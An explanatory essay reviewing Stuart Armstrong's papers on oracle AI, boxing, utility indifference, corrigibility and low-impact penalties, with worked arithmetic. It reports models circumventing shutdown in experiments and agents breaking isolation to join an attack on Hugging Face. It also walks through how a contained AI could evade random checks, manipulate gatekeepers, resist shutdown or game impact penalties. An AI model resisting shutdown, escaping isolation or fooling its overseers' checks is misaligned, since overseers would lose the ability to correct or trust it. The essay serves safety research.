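# Stuart Armstrong's papers on oracle AI, utility indifference and low impact, 2012 to 2017

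## Oracle AI and the 2012 survey of ways to control it

Between 2012 and 2017, Stuart Armstrong and several co-authors published papers on how people could keep a very capable AI from doing harm if they did not know how to give it good values. The papers explore three approaches. An *oracle AI* is an AI meant only to answer questions. *Utility indifference* adjusts an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by making a chosen event, such as its own shutdown, more or less likely. *Low impact* means leaving the world close to how it would have been without the AI, which Armstrong tried to achieve by penalising an AI for the changes it makes.

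According to the biography in the University of Saskatchewan's *Models of AI Safety*, Armstrong trained as a mathematician, received his doctorate from Oxford in 2006, and worked on geometry in Vienna and then on computational biochemistry. He became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2011. FHI, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied the gravest dangers facing humanity and its long-term prospects, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy for nineteen years. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, by its own account.

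Armstrong was working on the same problem as Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A superintelligence would have great power to steer the future, and it would use that power to pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, including any mistakes in how they wrote them.

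### Expected utility and the off-switch

Most of the arguments in the series treat an AI as a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number. The notation P(A|B) stands for the probability of A given B, so P(rain | dark clouds) is the chance of rain when the clouds are dark. For each action a open to it, the agent takes every outcome w that might follow, multiplies the utility of w by its probability given a, and adds up the results:

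EU(a) = Σ P(w|a) × U(w)

It then picks the action with the highest total.

For example, a letter-sorting machine might have a utility equal to the number of letters it sorts this week. It will sort 100 if it keeps running and none if the staff shut it down at the start of the week. If it leaves the off-switch alone, there is a 10% chance that the staff will shut it down. Disabling the switch would cut that chance to 1% but take the time needed to sort two letters.

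EU(leave the switch) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

EU(disable the switch) = 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 0 = 97.02

An AI has reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because shutdown halts progress towards almost any goal, whether the goal is letters, theorems or cured patients. Money, computing power and influence over people also help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to gather them whatever its makers asked for.

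The conclusion depends on the numbers. If disabling the switch meant twelve fewer letters, the total would fall to 0.99 × 88, or about 87, and the machine would leave the switch alone. The conclusion also depends on the machine being able to reach the switch. An AI that has no hands and only produces answers therefore looks like a promising solution.

### The machine that the survey assumes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined that hope in detail in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Anders Sandberg was a colleague at FHI, and the name "Oracle AI" came from Bostrom, according to the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. The three assumed a fairly simple set-up. The AI runs on hardware of limited size, such as a single computer, and has no robot arms or other means of acting on the world directly. It can read a large store of human knowledge,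 and it answers typed questions through a narrow channel such as text on a screen. It may be far more intelligent than its operators, who can reset it to an earlier state.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that an oracle would have goals, even though a pocket calculator answers questions without having any. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes from 2014, quotes his argument at length. He reasoned that good answers are a tiny fraction of all the strings a computer could print, so a machine that finds them has to decide what to learn and which lines of thought to follow, which amounts to pursuing a goal. The LessWrong article adds that an oracle might conclude that it should turn all the matter outside its box into computer hardware, because more computing power makes for better answers.

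That last step further assumes that the search for answers also covers actions in the world. A chess program searches through millions of positions, but its search does not include actions such as buying a faster processor. The central question is whether a general question-answerer could stay limited in the same way. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not assume it could, and much of their survey concerns oracles with goals of their own.

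Even the goal "answer accurately" is hard to write down. An answer can be true but useless. In Bostrom's example, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an oracle asked about the next election lists the projected positions and momenta of nearby particles. So the oracle needs some measure of how informative an answer is to a human reader, and nobody knows how to program one. If people grade the answers instead, the oracle gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. If the grade depends on how events turn out, the oracle gains whenever its answer makes events easier to predict. Armstrong tried to remove this last difficulty in his formal oracle designs of 2017.

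### Four methods and their weak points

The survey sorts its methods into three families. *Capability control* limits what the oracle can do or find out. *Motivational control* shapes what it tries to do. *Checks and balances* use other AIs to monitor it.

The best-known form of capability control is *boxing*, which means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a chosen output channel. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the physical side of this "reasonably easy" and wanted it in every oracle project. Bostrom's book warns that a computer with no antenna might still send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. The box therefore needs a metal mesh around it, and a designer who missed this weakness has probably missed others. The worst weakness is the output channel itself, which is deliberate. As the companion notes *Superintelligence 13* point out,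 an AI must interact with the world to be of any use, and whoever reads its answers can do what the machine cannot. In informal role-plays, people playing the oracle talked their gatekeepers into releasing them surprisingly often.

A recent incident also casts doubt on "reasonably easy". In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another discovered a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents shared company infrastructure rather than running on one sealed computer, so the case is better evidence of how well a busy developer maintains its barriers than of how strong a barrier could be.

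If the danger lies in an oracle's answers, its operators can limit how much information they contain. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 20 × log₂(10,000), or about 266 bits, which leaves far more room for persuasion. But Bostrom notes that a user could rebuild the code of an unrestricted AI by asking an oracle whether each binary digit of the program is a zero. A one-megabyte program would take eight million such questions. Even a single bit can do a lot of damage if it answers the question "Is this design safe to switch on?" Tighter limits also mean that people learn less from the oracle, so its owners will always have a reason to loosen them.

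Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested resetting the oracle after each answer to remove its incentive to lie now in order to get easier questions later. Suppose an oracle scores one point for every correct answer and expects 100 more questions, each of which it has a 60% chance of getting right. If it answers honestly today, it expects 1 + 60 = 61 points. If a false answer today would steer its users towards easier questions, which it would get right 90% of the time, it expects 0 + 90 = 90 points from lying, so it lies. If the operators wipe its memory after each answer, and its utility function counts only the present answer, lying loses it a point and gains it nothing.

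Both conditions matter, and the reset supplies only the loss of memory. An oracle that cares about the scores of its later copies still has a reason to manipulate people on their behalf. It can even pass information to them, because users remember its answer and may type parts of it into the next question. Resetting also prevents the oracle from taking follow-up questions unless someone feeds the earlier exchange back in, which reopens the channel that the reset closed.

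Operators can also test an oracle by checking a random sample of its answers. Suppose it errs on a fraction p of all questions. The chance that n random checks turn up no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see what 1,000 clean checks are worth, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A run of 1,000 clean checks gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean checks.

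This test fails if the oracle can tell which answers someone will check. It could then answer those 1,000 questions perfectly and lie on any of the others, and the 0.3% would apply only to questions that people didn't need its help to answer. Hiding the choice of sample is easy, but people can check only some kinds of question, and a clever oracle will know which. It can expect a mathematician to verify a proof line by line, and guess that nobody will verify a forecast of what a new technology does to society in fifty years. Bostrom made the same point in 2014, arguing that random checks reduce the work of verifying answers that are hard to check, but give no assurance about answers that nobody can check.

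Even perfectly blind sampling can miss rare lies. If an oracle deceives its users once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 checks have only about a 10% chance of catching it, and a single deception may be enough for the oracle to achieve its aim.

The other two families of control methods were no more successful. Under motivational control, the authors considered limiting the oracle in space and time by giving it goals that allowed it only certain resources and a certain period in which to think. They believed that a few good ideas might make such limits precise enough to code. Bostrom later described an obstacle. Programmers would define "resources" with the physical concepts they have, and a superintelligence might discover that some of those concepts are as mistaken as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. The survey also touches on proxy measures of human survival,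 and on a "calculated indifference" that belongs with utility indifference.

The book describes a version of checks and balances in which several slightly different oracles answer the same question, and people see the answer only if all of them agree. Because there are many ways to lie and only one truth, oracles that cannot communicate should find it easiest to agree on the truth. This method works when the oracles' mistakes are independent, but it fails if the builders gave every oracle the same faulty definition of a good answer.

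### The verdict and the world outside the box

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found their review of control methods "generally discouraging". They wanted physical controls on every oracle but did not think these were enough on their own. They considered the other methods inadequate, problematic or in some cases dangerous, and warned in particular against naively relying on a virtual world to confine an oracle.

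They still judged oracles safer than unrestricted AI, and recommended steering research on highly intelligent AI towards the oracle model. They argued that getting accurate answers out of an AI and keeping it contained are simpler problems than making an AI safe in general, and that many of the motivational methods work better on an AI that is already in a box. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) argued more bluntly that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on them, but that they are still "strictly safer" than general AIs.

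That holds for the same machine with and without a box, but it is less clear for two different projects, because a team that trusts its box may switch on a machine it would otherwise have left off. Bostrom concedes that boxing can encourage a false sense of security.

*Superintelligence* reused much of the survey, which Bostrom had helped to write. The book's main division, between capability control and motivation selection, matches two of the 2012 families. Its pages on oracles include the random checks and a version of Ord's reset in which the machine answers one preloaded question, stops, and starts afresh for the next. Checks and balances are no longer a separate family. The table of Bostrom's methods in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) has only two classes, with incentives, stunting (weaker hardware or poorer data) and tripwires (automatic shutdown) listed alongside boxing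 under capability control. Bostrom had also grown more doubtful about the ranking. He pointed out that an oracle gives its owner enormous power, so the safest machine to contain need not be the safest one for the world to have.

A related objection applies even if the box works. According to *Superintelligence 13*, boxing and similar methods only stall a superintelligence, and sooner or later somebody less careful builds one without a box, which overtakes the contained one. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, made the general case that there are several routes to disaster, each sufficient on its own, so blocking one of them is not enough. For example, if ten groups can build such a system and each has an independent 10% chance of leaving it uncontained, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

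The 2012 paper only partly addresses this objection. In considering the people around the machine, it warns that groups racing to be first will feel pressure to cut precautions. But it discusses competition only as a reason somebody might build a bad box. The objection is that a good box may coexist with a rival's unboxed AI, and the paper's conclusion leaves that case out. A reader could easily conclude that the danger ends once the technical problems of accuracy and containment are solved.

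The best defence of oracle AI is that it could serve as a stopgap. According to the same notes, a contained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help its owners reach a more stable situation before anyone catches up. I find no fault in the logic, but the plan then depends on the oracle's answers to questions such as how to build an AI with good values or how to persuade every rival to stop. Those answers are very hard to check, and random testing gives the least assurance about them.

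## Utility indifference and the shutdown problem

The letter-sorting machine disables its off-switch because it would sort fewer letters if it were shut down. Armstrong's first idea was to adjust the machine's goals so that it would lose nothing by being shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of treachery. A clever AI would seize the detonator, or the person holding it, before doing anything suspicious. If it valued being blown up as highly as getting away with its plan, it would have no reason to seize either, and the person could still use the detonator.

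Armstrong wanted a method that works when the AI's utility function is too complicated for people to understand. Writing the two values directly into the AI's goals would require a precise definition of treachery, and a programmer who had one could simply give treachery a very low utility and would not need a detonator.

### The compensating term

Suppose the firing circuit contains a random device. It either lets the signal through (X = 1) or blocks it (X = 0). Armstrong sorts all possible worlds into groups whose members share the same history up to X. Within a group E, the set E1 contains the worlds where X = 1, and E0 contains the worlds where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of these sets, weighted by probability. If u is the AI's original utility function, the new one, v, is:

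v(w) = u(w) for every world w in E0

v(w) = u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0) for every world w in E1

Worlds in which X never takes place also keep their old utility. The added amount, −U(E1) + U(E0), is the compensating term. It makes the two sides equal:

Average of v over E0 = U(E0)

Average of v over E1 = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0)

For example, say that a working detonator leaves the agent with 0 and a failed one leaves it with 100. The person is about to press the button, the signal gets through with probability 0.99, and disarming the detonator costs 5. Under u, the agent disarms it:

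EU(leave it alone) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

EU(disarm) = 100 − 5 = 95

Under v, the compensating term adds 100 to the worlds where the detonator goes off:

EU(leave it alone) = 0.99 × (0 + 100) + 0.01 × 100 = 100

EU(disarm) = 95

If the agent disarms the detonator, it survives whatever the value of X. Its utility is then 95 either way, so the compensating term is zero and the agent has lost 5 by disarming it.

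Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement, or something similar, for X because its probability stays fixed and the agent cannot find out the result in advance. If the agent learned beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, it would have to calculate the average utility of a set of worlds with total probability zero. That means dividing zero by zero, which could make the program fail in unpredictable ways.

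The agent in the example assigns a value of 100 to leaving the detonator alone, just as it would if it were certain that the signal would fail. This holds for any probability p, because p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0). Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, stated explicitly that the agent acts as if X = 1 could never happen, although its beliefs remain accurate. He preferred this to making an AI falsely believe that nobody would ever press the button, because a false belief in a superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. He later used the same method to make oracles indifferent to whether anyone reads their answers, and to keep several low-impact AIs from working together.

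Indifference gives the agent no reason to protect the shutdown button, and the agent might take it apart for raw materials. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the compensating term but raise the value of treachery in worlds where X never happens. Armstrong recognised that this would defeat the purpose.

### Changing an agent's goals

The 2015 paper extends the method from shutdown to changes of goal. An agent that learns its values from people may want to interfere with that learning. In Armstrong's example, an agent gives equal weight to two theories of what is right, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it knows that its programmers would answer "cakes" if it asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking.

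Armstrong's solution pays the agent for the change. When the programmers replace its old utility function with a new one, the agent receives:

new utility − E(new utility | the change happens) + E(old utility | the change fails)

Here E(A|B) means the expected value of A given B. On average the first two terms cancel, so the agent expects as much from the change as from keeping its old goal. It pursues the old goal until the change and the new one afterwards. The drawback is short-sightedness. Armstrong notes that the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

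### Corrigibility and its five requirements

At the same 2015 workshop, Armstrong and three MIRI researchers presented a broader account of the problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They studied a small part of this, the *shutdown problem*, and set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function must make it:

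- shut down when somebody presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent the press
- have no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it
- build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose that normal work is worth 100 and the staff are as likely as not to press the button. For a cost of 5 to its normal work, the agent can reassure them, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utility then depends on the reward:

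| Shutdown reward | Leave the staff alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent manipulates people into leaving the shutdown button alone. If it is too high, the agent may do something harmful on purpose so that people press the button. A reward of 100 works only while normal work is also worth 100 to the agent. If the value it expects from normal work rises to 1,000, it again has a reason to resist shutdown.

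Soares and colleagues were also dissatisfied with penalties for manipulation. An agent that could gain by deceiving its programmers would look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover, and they thought it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

They turned instead to a variation on Armstrong's compensating term, which adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. After an action a, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown utility plus:

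f(a) = E(normal utility | no press, a) − E(shutdown utility | press, a)

This agent shuts down when told to, and it will not give up even a little utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. But its expected utility from an action a is E(normal utility | no press, a) whether or not anyone presses the button, so it chooses its actions as if nobody ever will, which leads to two faults.

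One problem concerns the machines the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and the project is worth 100 if the software ignores shutdown commands and 99 if it obeys them. The agent will write software that ignores them, however badly its shutdown utility rates machinery that keeps running, because f(a) cancels that loss. It therefore fails the requirement about building other agents.

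The other fault gives the agent a reason to press its own button. In the paper's example, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem remained wide open. They found even the meaning of "shut down" unclear. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once, but dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the AI running for days.

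### Fallenstein's lottery

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, used a lottery to show how far the coin-toss fault extends. A ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning 1,000,000. An ordinary agent values it at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and declines. The indifferent agent can buy the ticket and build a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. It considers only the worlds where the button is not pressed, and the ticket wins in all of those, so it values the plan at 999,999. It would accept almost any gamble if it could arrange to be switched off after a loss.

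Armstrong replied that his original version instead compares the worlds where a random device lets the shutdown signal through with those where the device blocks it. If the ticket loses and the button is pressed, the agent values the result as if the signal had failed and left it running with a worthless ticket. That is worth −1, so the whole plan is again worth −0.9. This works only if the agent can't influence the random device. If it can rig the device to let the signal through unless the ticket wins, the fault returns.

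Fallenstein accepted the reply but found another problem. Suppose the device blocks one signal in a million. The agent arranges for somebody to press its button, then bets all 100 units of its money, at odds of ten to one, that the device will block the signal. The agent acts as if the signal will be blocked, so it values the bet at +1,000, but it will almost certainly lose everything. Anyone who knows how the agent works can use such bets to take whatever it controls, which may well belong to its owners.

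Soares and colleagues likewise wrote that Armstrong's version leads to bad gambles, though they credited it with avoiding the problem with building other agents. Armstrong was less sure, and conceded in his 2015 paper that his agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might build agents without it. He suggested that a small change could help.

### Indifference for learning agents

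Two further papers extended the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked whether such an agent would learn to avoid people who interrupt it. In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A standard algorithm called Q-learning avoids this bias because it estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, whatever it actually does. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fixed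 this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They also proved that an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense. The proofs require interruptions to be somewhat random at first, so that the agent can still explore. The paper left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible.

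Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted the techniques by three aims. The first is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. The second is to make the agent act as if an event will never happen, the same behaviour that produced Fallenstein's bad bets. The third is to switch the agent from one reward to another without it preparing for or resisting the change.

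Armstrong and O'Rourke's running example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. It expects a reward of 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, compared with 149/300, or about 0.50, if it judges ages honestly. One solution bases the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which the robot cannot influence. They also point out a weakness in compensating an agent for switching rewards, which is that the agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting the compensation from its own program.

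### Later work on the shutdown problem

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested a simple version of indifference in which an agent that reaches a state where people can shut it down gets the same utility from shutting down as from continuing. The agent enters that state and accepts shutdown if avoiding it would slightly lower its utility, but avoids it if doing so brings a small benefit, perhaps because the agent can reuse the shutdown button's hardware. Making the agent exactly indifferent at every moment doesn't help, because nothing then determines which action it takes.

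Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguished two standards for obeying shutdown orders. An agent meets the stronger one if it would shut down whenever a person told it to, even in circumstances where that person would not normally give the order. The weaker one requires it to obey only the orders that actually arise. Indifference secures only the weaker standard, and only under several assumptions, including that the person can still see when shutdown is needed and that the agent's earlier actions have not left it unable to shut down. The second assumption is doubtful because an indifferent agent plans as if no order will come, and so does nothing to stay ready for one.

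Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, *causal indifference*, does better. The agent imagines two cases in which something outside its control determines whether the button is pressed. It adds its normal utility in the case where the button stays unpressed to its shutdown utility in the case where it is pressed. In the coin example, imagining the button unpressed does not change the coin, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent also has a reason to build machinery that can shut down, because it plans for both cases. Carey and Everitt found that it still lacks a reason to keep people properly informed.

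The difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems from weaker assumptions about an agent's preferences:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually prefer one or the other. For example, say that an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent will have a preference in at least 30 of them.
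- A patient agent will give up something now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

These theorems don't apply to Armstrong's agent because its preference between two outcomes can change with the other options available. Thornley saw some promise in this but cited the faults that Soares and colleagues had found. He was exploring agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent could prefer five facts to four in lives of equal length, yet have no preference between a short life and a long one.

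In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead gave up the single utility function. He proved that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a class where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. His design ranks separate utilities for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task, with weights chosen so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. For a single round of decisions, he proved that the agent waits for a person's approval and leaves the switch alone. Over longer periods, he proved only an upper limit on the probability of failure, which depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five utilities. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in teaching a machine what deference and honesty are.

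By contrast, Vincent Conitzer proposed in March 2026 an agent whose main goal is for people to switch it off, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Such an agent might cause harm to make people press the button, the same danger that Soares and colleagues saw in too large a shutdown reward.

Utility indifference changes an agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by resisting shutdown. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) instead gives reasons for not undermining human oversight, and Anthropic trains its models on them.

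Experiments can partly answer whether trained models resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a test of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues. The models were solving mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

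Thorstad concludes that we can learn little from such results about an AI whose actions would lead to a catastrophe. The task was harmless, and the models may have thought they were supposed to finish it. He also questions the general argument from self-preservation, because staying switched on may help with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results of a mathematics test, but they are less of an answer to Thornley, whose theorems describe what an agent with certain preferences would do and leave open which preferences training will produce.

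All three of those models are now old, and a fixed test loses value once its scenarios leak into the training data for newer models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by replaying recordings of AI agents doing ordinary tasks and inserting a shutdown request at different points, so developers can turn new recordings into new tests.

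## Low impact as a substitute for good goals

An agent that accepts shutdown can still do great damage before anyone turns it off. Armstrong's next idea was to limit the damage by having the AI change the world only slightly. A badly chosen goal would then matter much less, and people would have time to notice the mistake and correct it.

### From Tokyo's streets to strawberry pesticides

The idea grew out of a passage in the 2012 oracle survey. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom looked for measurable signs that humanity had survived, such as stock indices or the number of people crossing certain streets in Tokyo. An oracle could then have the goal of keeping those numbers normal. But an AI in control of the world could do that after killing everyone, perhaps by wheeling mannequins across the road.

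In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong proposed gauging an AI's impact by comparing millions of measurements of the world with those of a world without the AI. His list included the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through each city and the pesticide used on strawberries. He admitted that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos without changing these figures. But faking millions of them is hard, and he hoped that an AI with a modest goal, such as making up to a thousand paperclips, would not find it worth the risk.

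Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would exert enormous power. Tiny disturbances grow into large ones, so the AI would release swarms of microscopic machines to push the world back to where it would have been. In his example, an oracle prints "YES", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself.

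The reply to this is that Armstrong wanted the AI to estimate the probability of an event with and without itself, and only then subtract one from the other. If it gives the hurricane a 10% chance in both cases, the difference is zero, even though the AI is sure that its presence will change the weather somehow. Another commenter added that the AI can always do nothing, so it would release the machines only if the penalty for doing so was smaller than the value of its goal. Both points help, but the first covers only effects that the AI can't predict, and Yudkowsky's oracle does foresee the hurricane.

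### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong developed these ideas with Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at FHI. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a general form for the AI's utility function. Armstrong announced the paper on a forum two years later, in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). The formula is:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's ordinary goal, R is the impact penalty, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Without the cap, a large enough gain in paperclips could outweigh any amount of impact. They wrote that R has no upper limit, but under two of their definitions it cannot exceed 1, so μ must then be large for the penalty to outweigh gains in u.

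To measure its impact, the AI needs a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which the AI is never turned on. The signal that turns it on travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it is blocked. The AI compares the future given X with the future given ¬X. The builders can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because the probability of an outcome A given ¬X, written P(A|¬X), doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

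One difficulty is that people would probably notice the failure and try again, which would put the AI back into the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that Armstrong's other methods could make the AI ignore such attempts, but did not work out the details. They also wanted to put the AI in a box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running, because its existence would otherwise make news and count as impact.

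### What counts as a change

Switching on an AI physically changes everything, because atoms end up in different places and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to count only important changes that the AI could foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein call this low impact because many other small things could have swung the result.

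Their most concrete definition, "twenty billion questions", expands the list from 2012. It might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is the largest difference for any V:

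R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

The variables don't need exact definitions, because the method relies on having so many of them that an AI can't gain power without disturbing some.

Taking the largest single difference can miss a large change spread over many outcomes, though. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to hold any of a million sets of values, and that an AI takeover makes it equally likely to hold any of a million others. Each difference is one in a million, so R is almost zero even though none of the original million sets can still occur. The measure in Armstrong's 2012 post adds the differences, which here would give 2, the highest possible total. The 2015 paper does allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

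Impact can also mean that the AI makes a difference to something people might value. For this, Armstrong and Levinstein take a large collection of utility functions u′ and a large collection of facts, and look for the greatest effect of X on any of them, given any set of facts S:

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

Measuring a plan's effects given particular facts stops opposite effects from cancelling out. If an AI's plan adds 10 to human welfare when the next harvest is good and subtracts 10 when it is bad, and both are equally likely, the average effect is zero, but the effect given a good harvest is 10. The collection of utility functions has to include one that represents human values, but nobody needs to know which one it is.

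The 2012 post also suggests that a low-impact AI should leave the relative importance of facts unchanged. Normally, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, the second fact matters more.

A different approach measures impact by the evidence it leaves. If no record remains of a person who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong imagined a far more capable version of the AI examining the whole world fifty years later for signs that the AI had ever run. The real AI would estimate what this examiner could find and try to leave as little evidence as possible. A commenter suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one removing the evidence. Armstrong replied that it would have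 to recreate the missing art and engineering, give new people false memories, and catch light that had already left the Earth with evidence of what happened.

In the 2015 version, the examiner receives a growing random sample of the data until the odds pass ten to one either that the AI ran or that it didn't. R is the share of the data this takes. A takeover leaves traces everywhere, so a thousandth of the data might be enough to detect it, while detecting a harmless AI might take half. The formula as printed therefore penalizes the harmless AI more and needs reversing, for example by using 1 − R.

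Finally, Armstrong and Levinstein considered comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their spread or their number of peaks. They expected a powerful, unrestrained AI to squeeze many possible futures into a few. The standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, Kullback-Leibler divergence, does not work here:

D = Σ P(w|¬X) × log[P(w|¬X) / P(w|X)]

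Every world w in which the AI stayed off has probability zero given X. The formula divides by that zero, so D is infinite for any AI, even a harmless one. Other measures stay finite, but any comparison of the distributions' shapes leaves out what the worlds contain, so an AI might find a disastrous future whose distribution has the right shape.

### Why the dial may have no safe setting

An obvious way to choose μ is to set it so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that lowering μ might take it through a million harmless settings and then straight to a dangerous one.

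In an invented example, doing nothing scores 0, a safe act has u = 1 and R = 2, and a takeover has u = 10 and R = 15. The last column shows the takeover's score if its R is 100 instead.

| μ | Safe act | Takeover, R = 15 | Takeover, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −60 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | −50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | −30 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 9.25 | 5 |

With R = 15, the takeover becomes better than doing nothing when μ falls below 10/15, or about 0.67. The safe act becomes better than doing nothing only when μ falls below 0.5, and the takeover is much better than both by then, so the AI doesn't choose the safe act at any value of μ. With R = 100, the AI chooses the safe act whenever μ is between about 0.09 and 0.5.

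The ceiling on u removes this trap. If the goal is worth at most 1 and the safe act achieves it fully, a takeover also has u = 1 but a higher penalty, so it always scores lower. But the ceiling helps only if a safe act exists. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that often none would, because people would report and discuss anything the AI visibly achieved, and that could affect later AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. The AI would then have to do nothing or have a large impact.

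The people turning the dial may also fail to notice that they have gone too far. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its operators do not.

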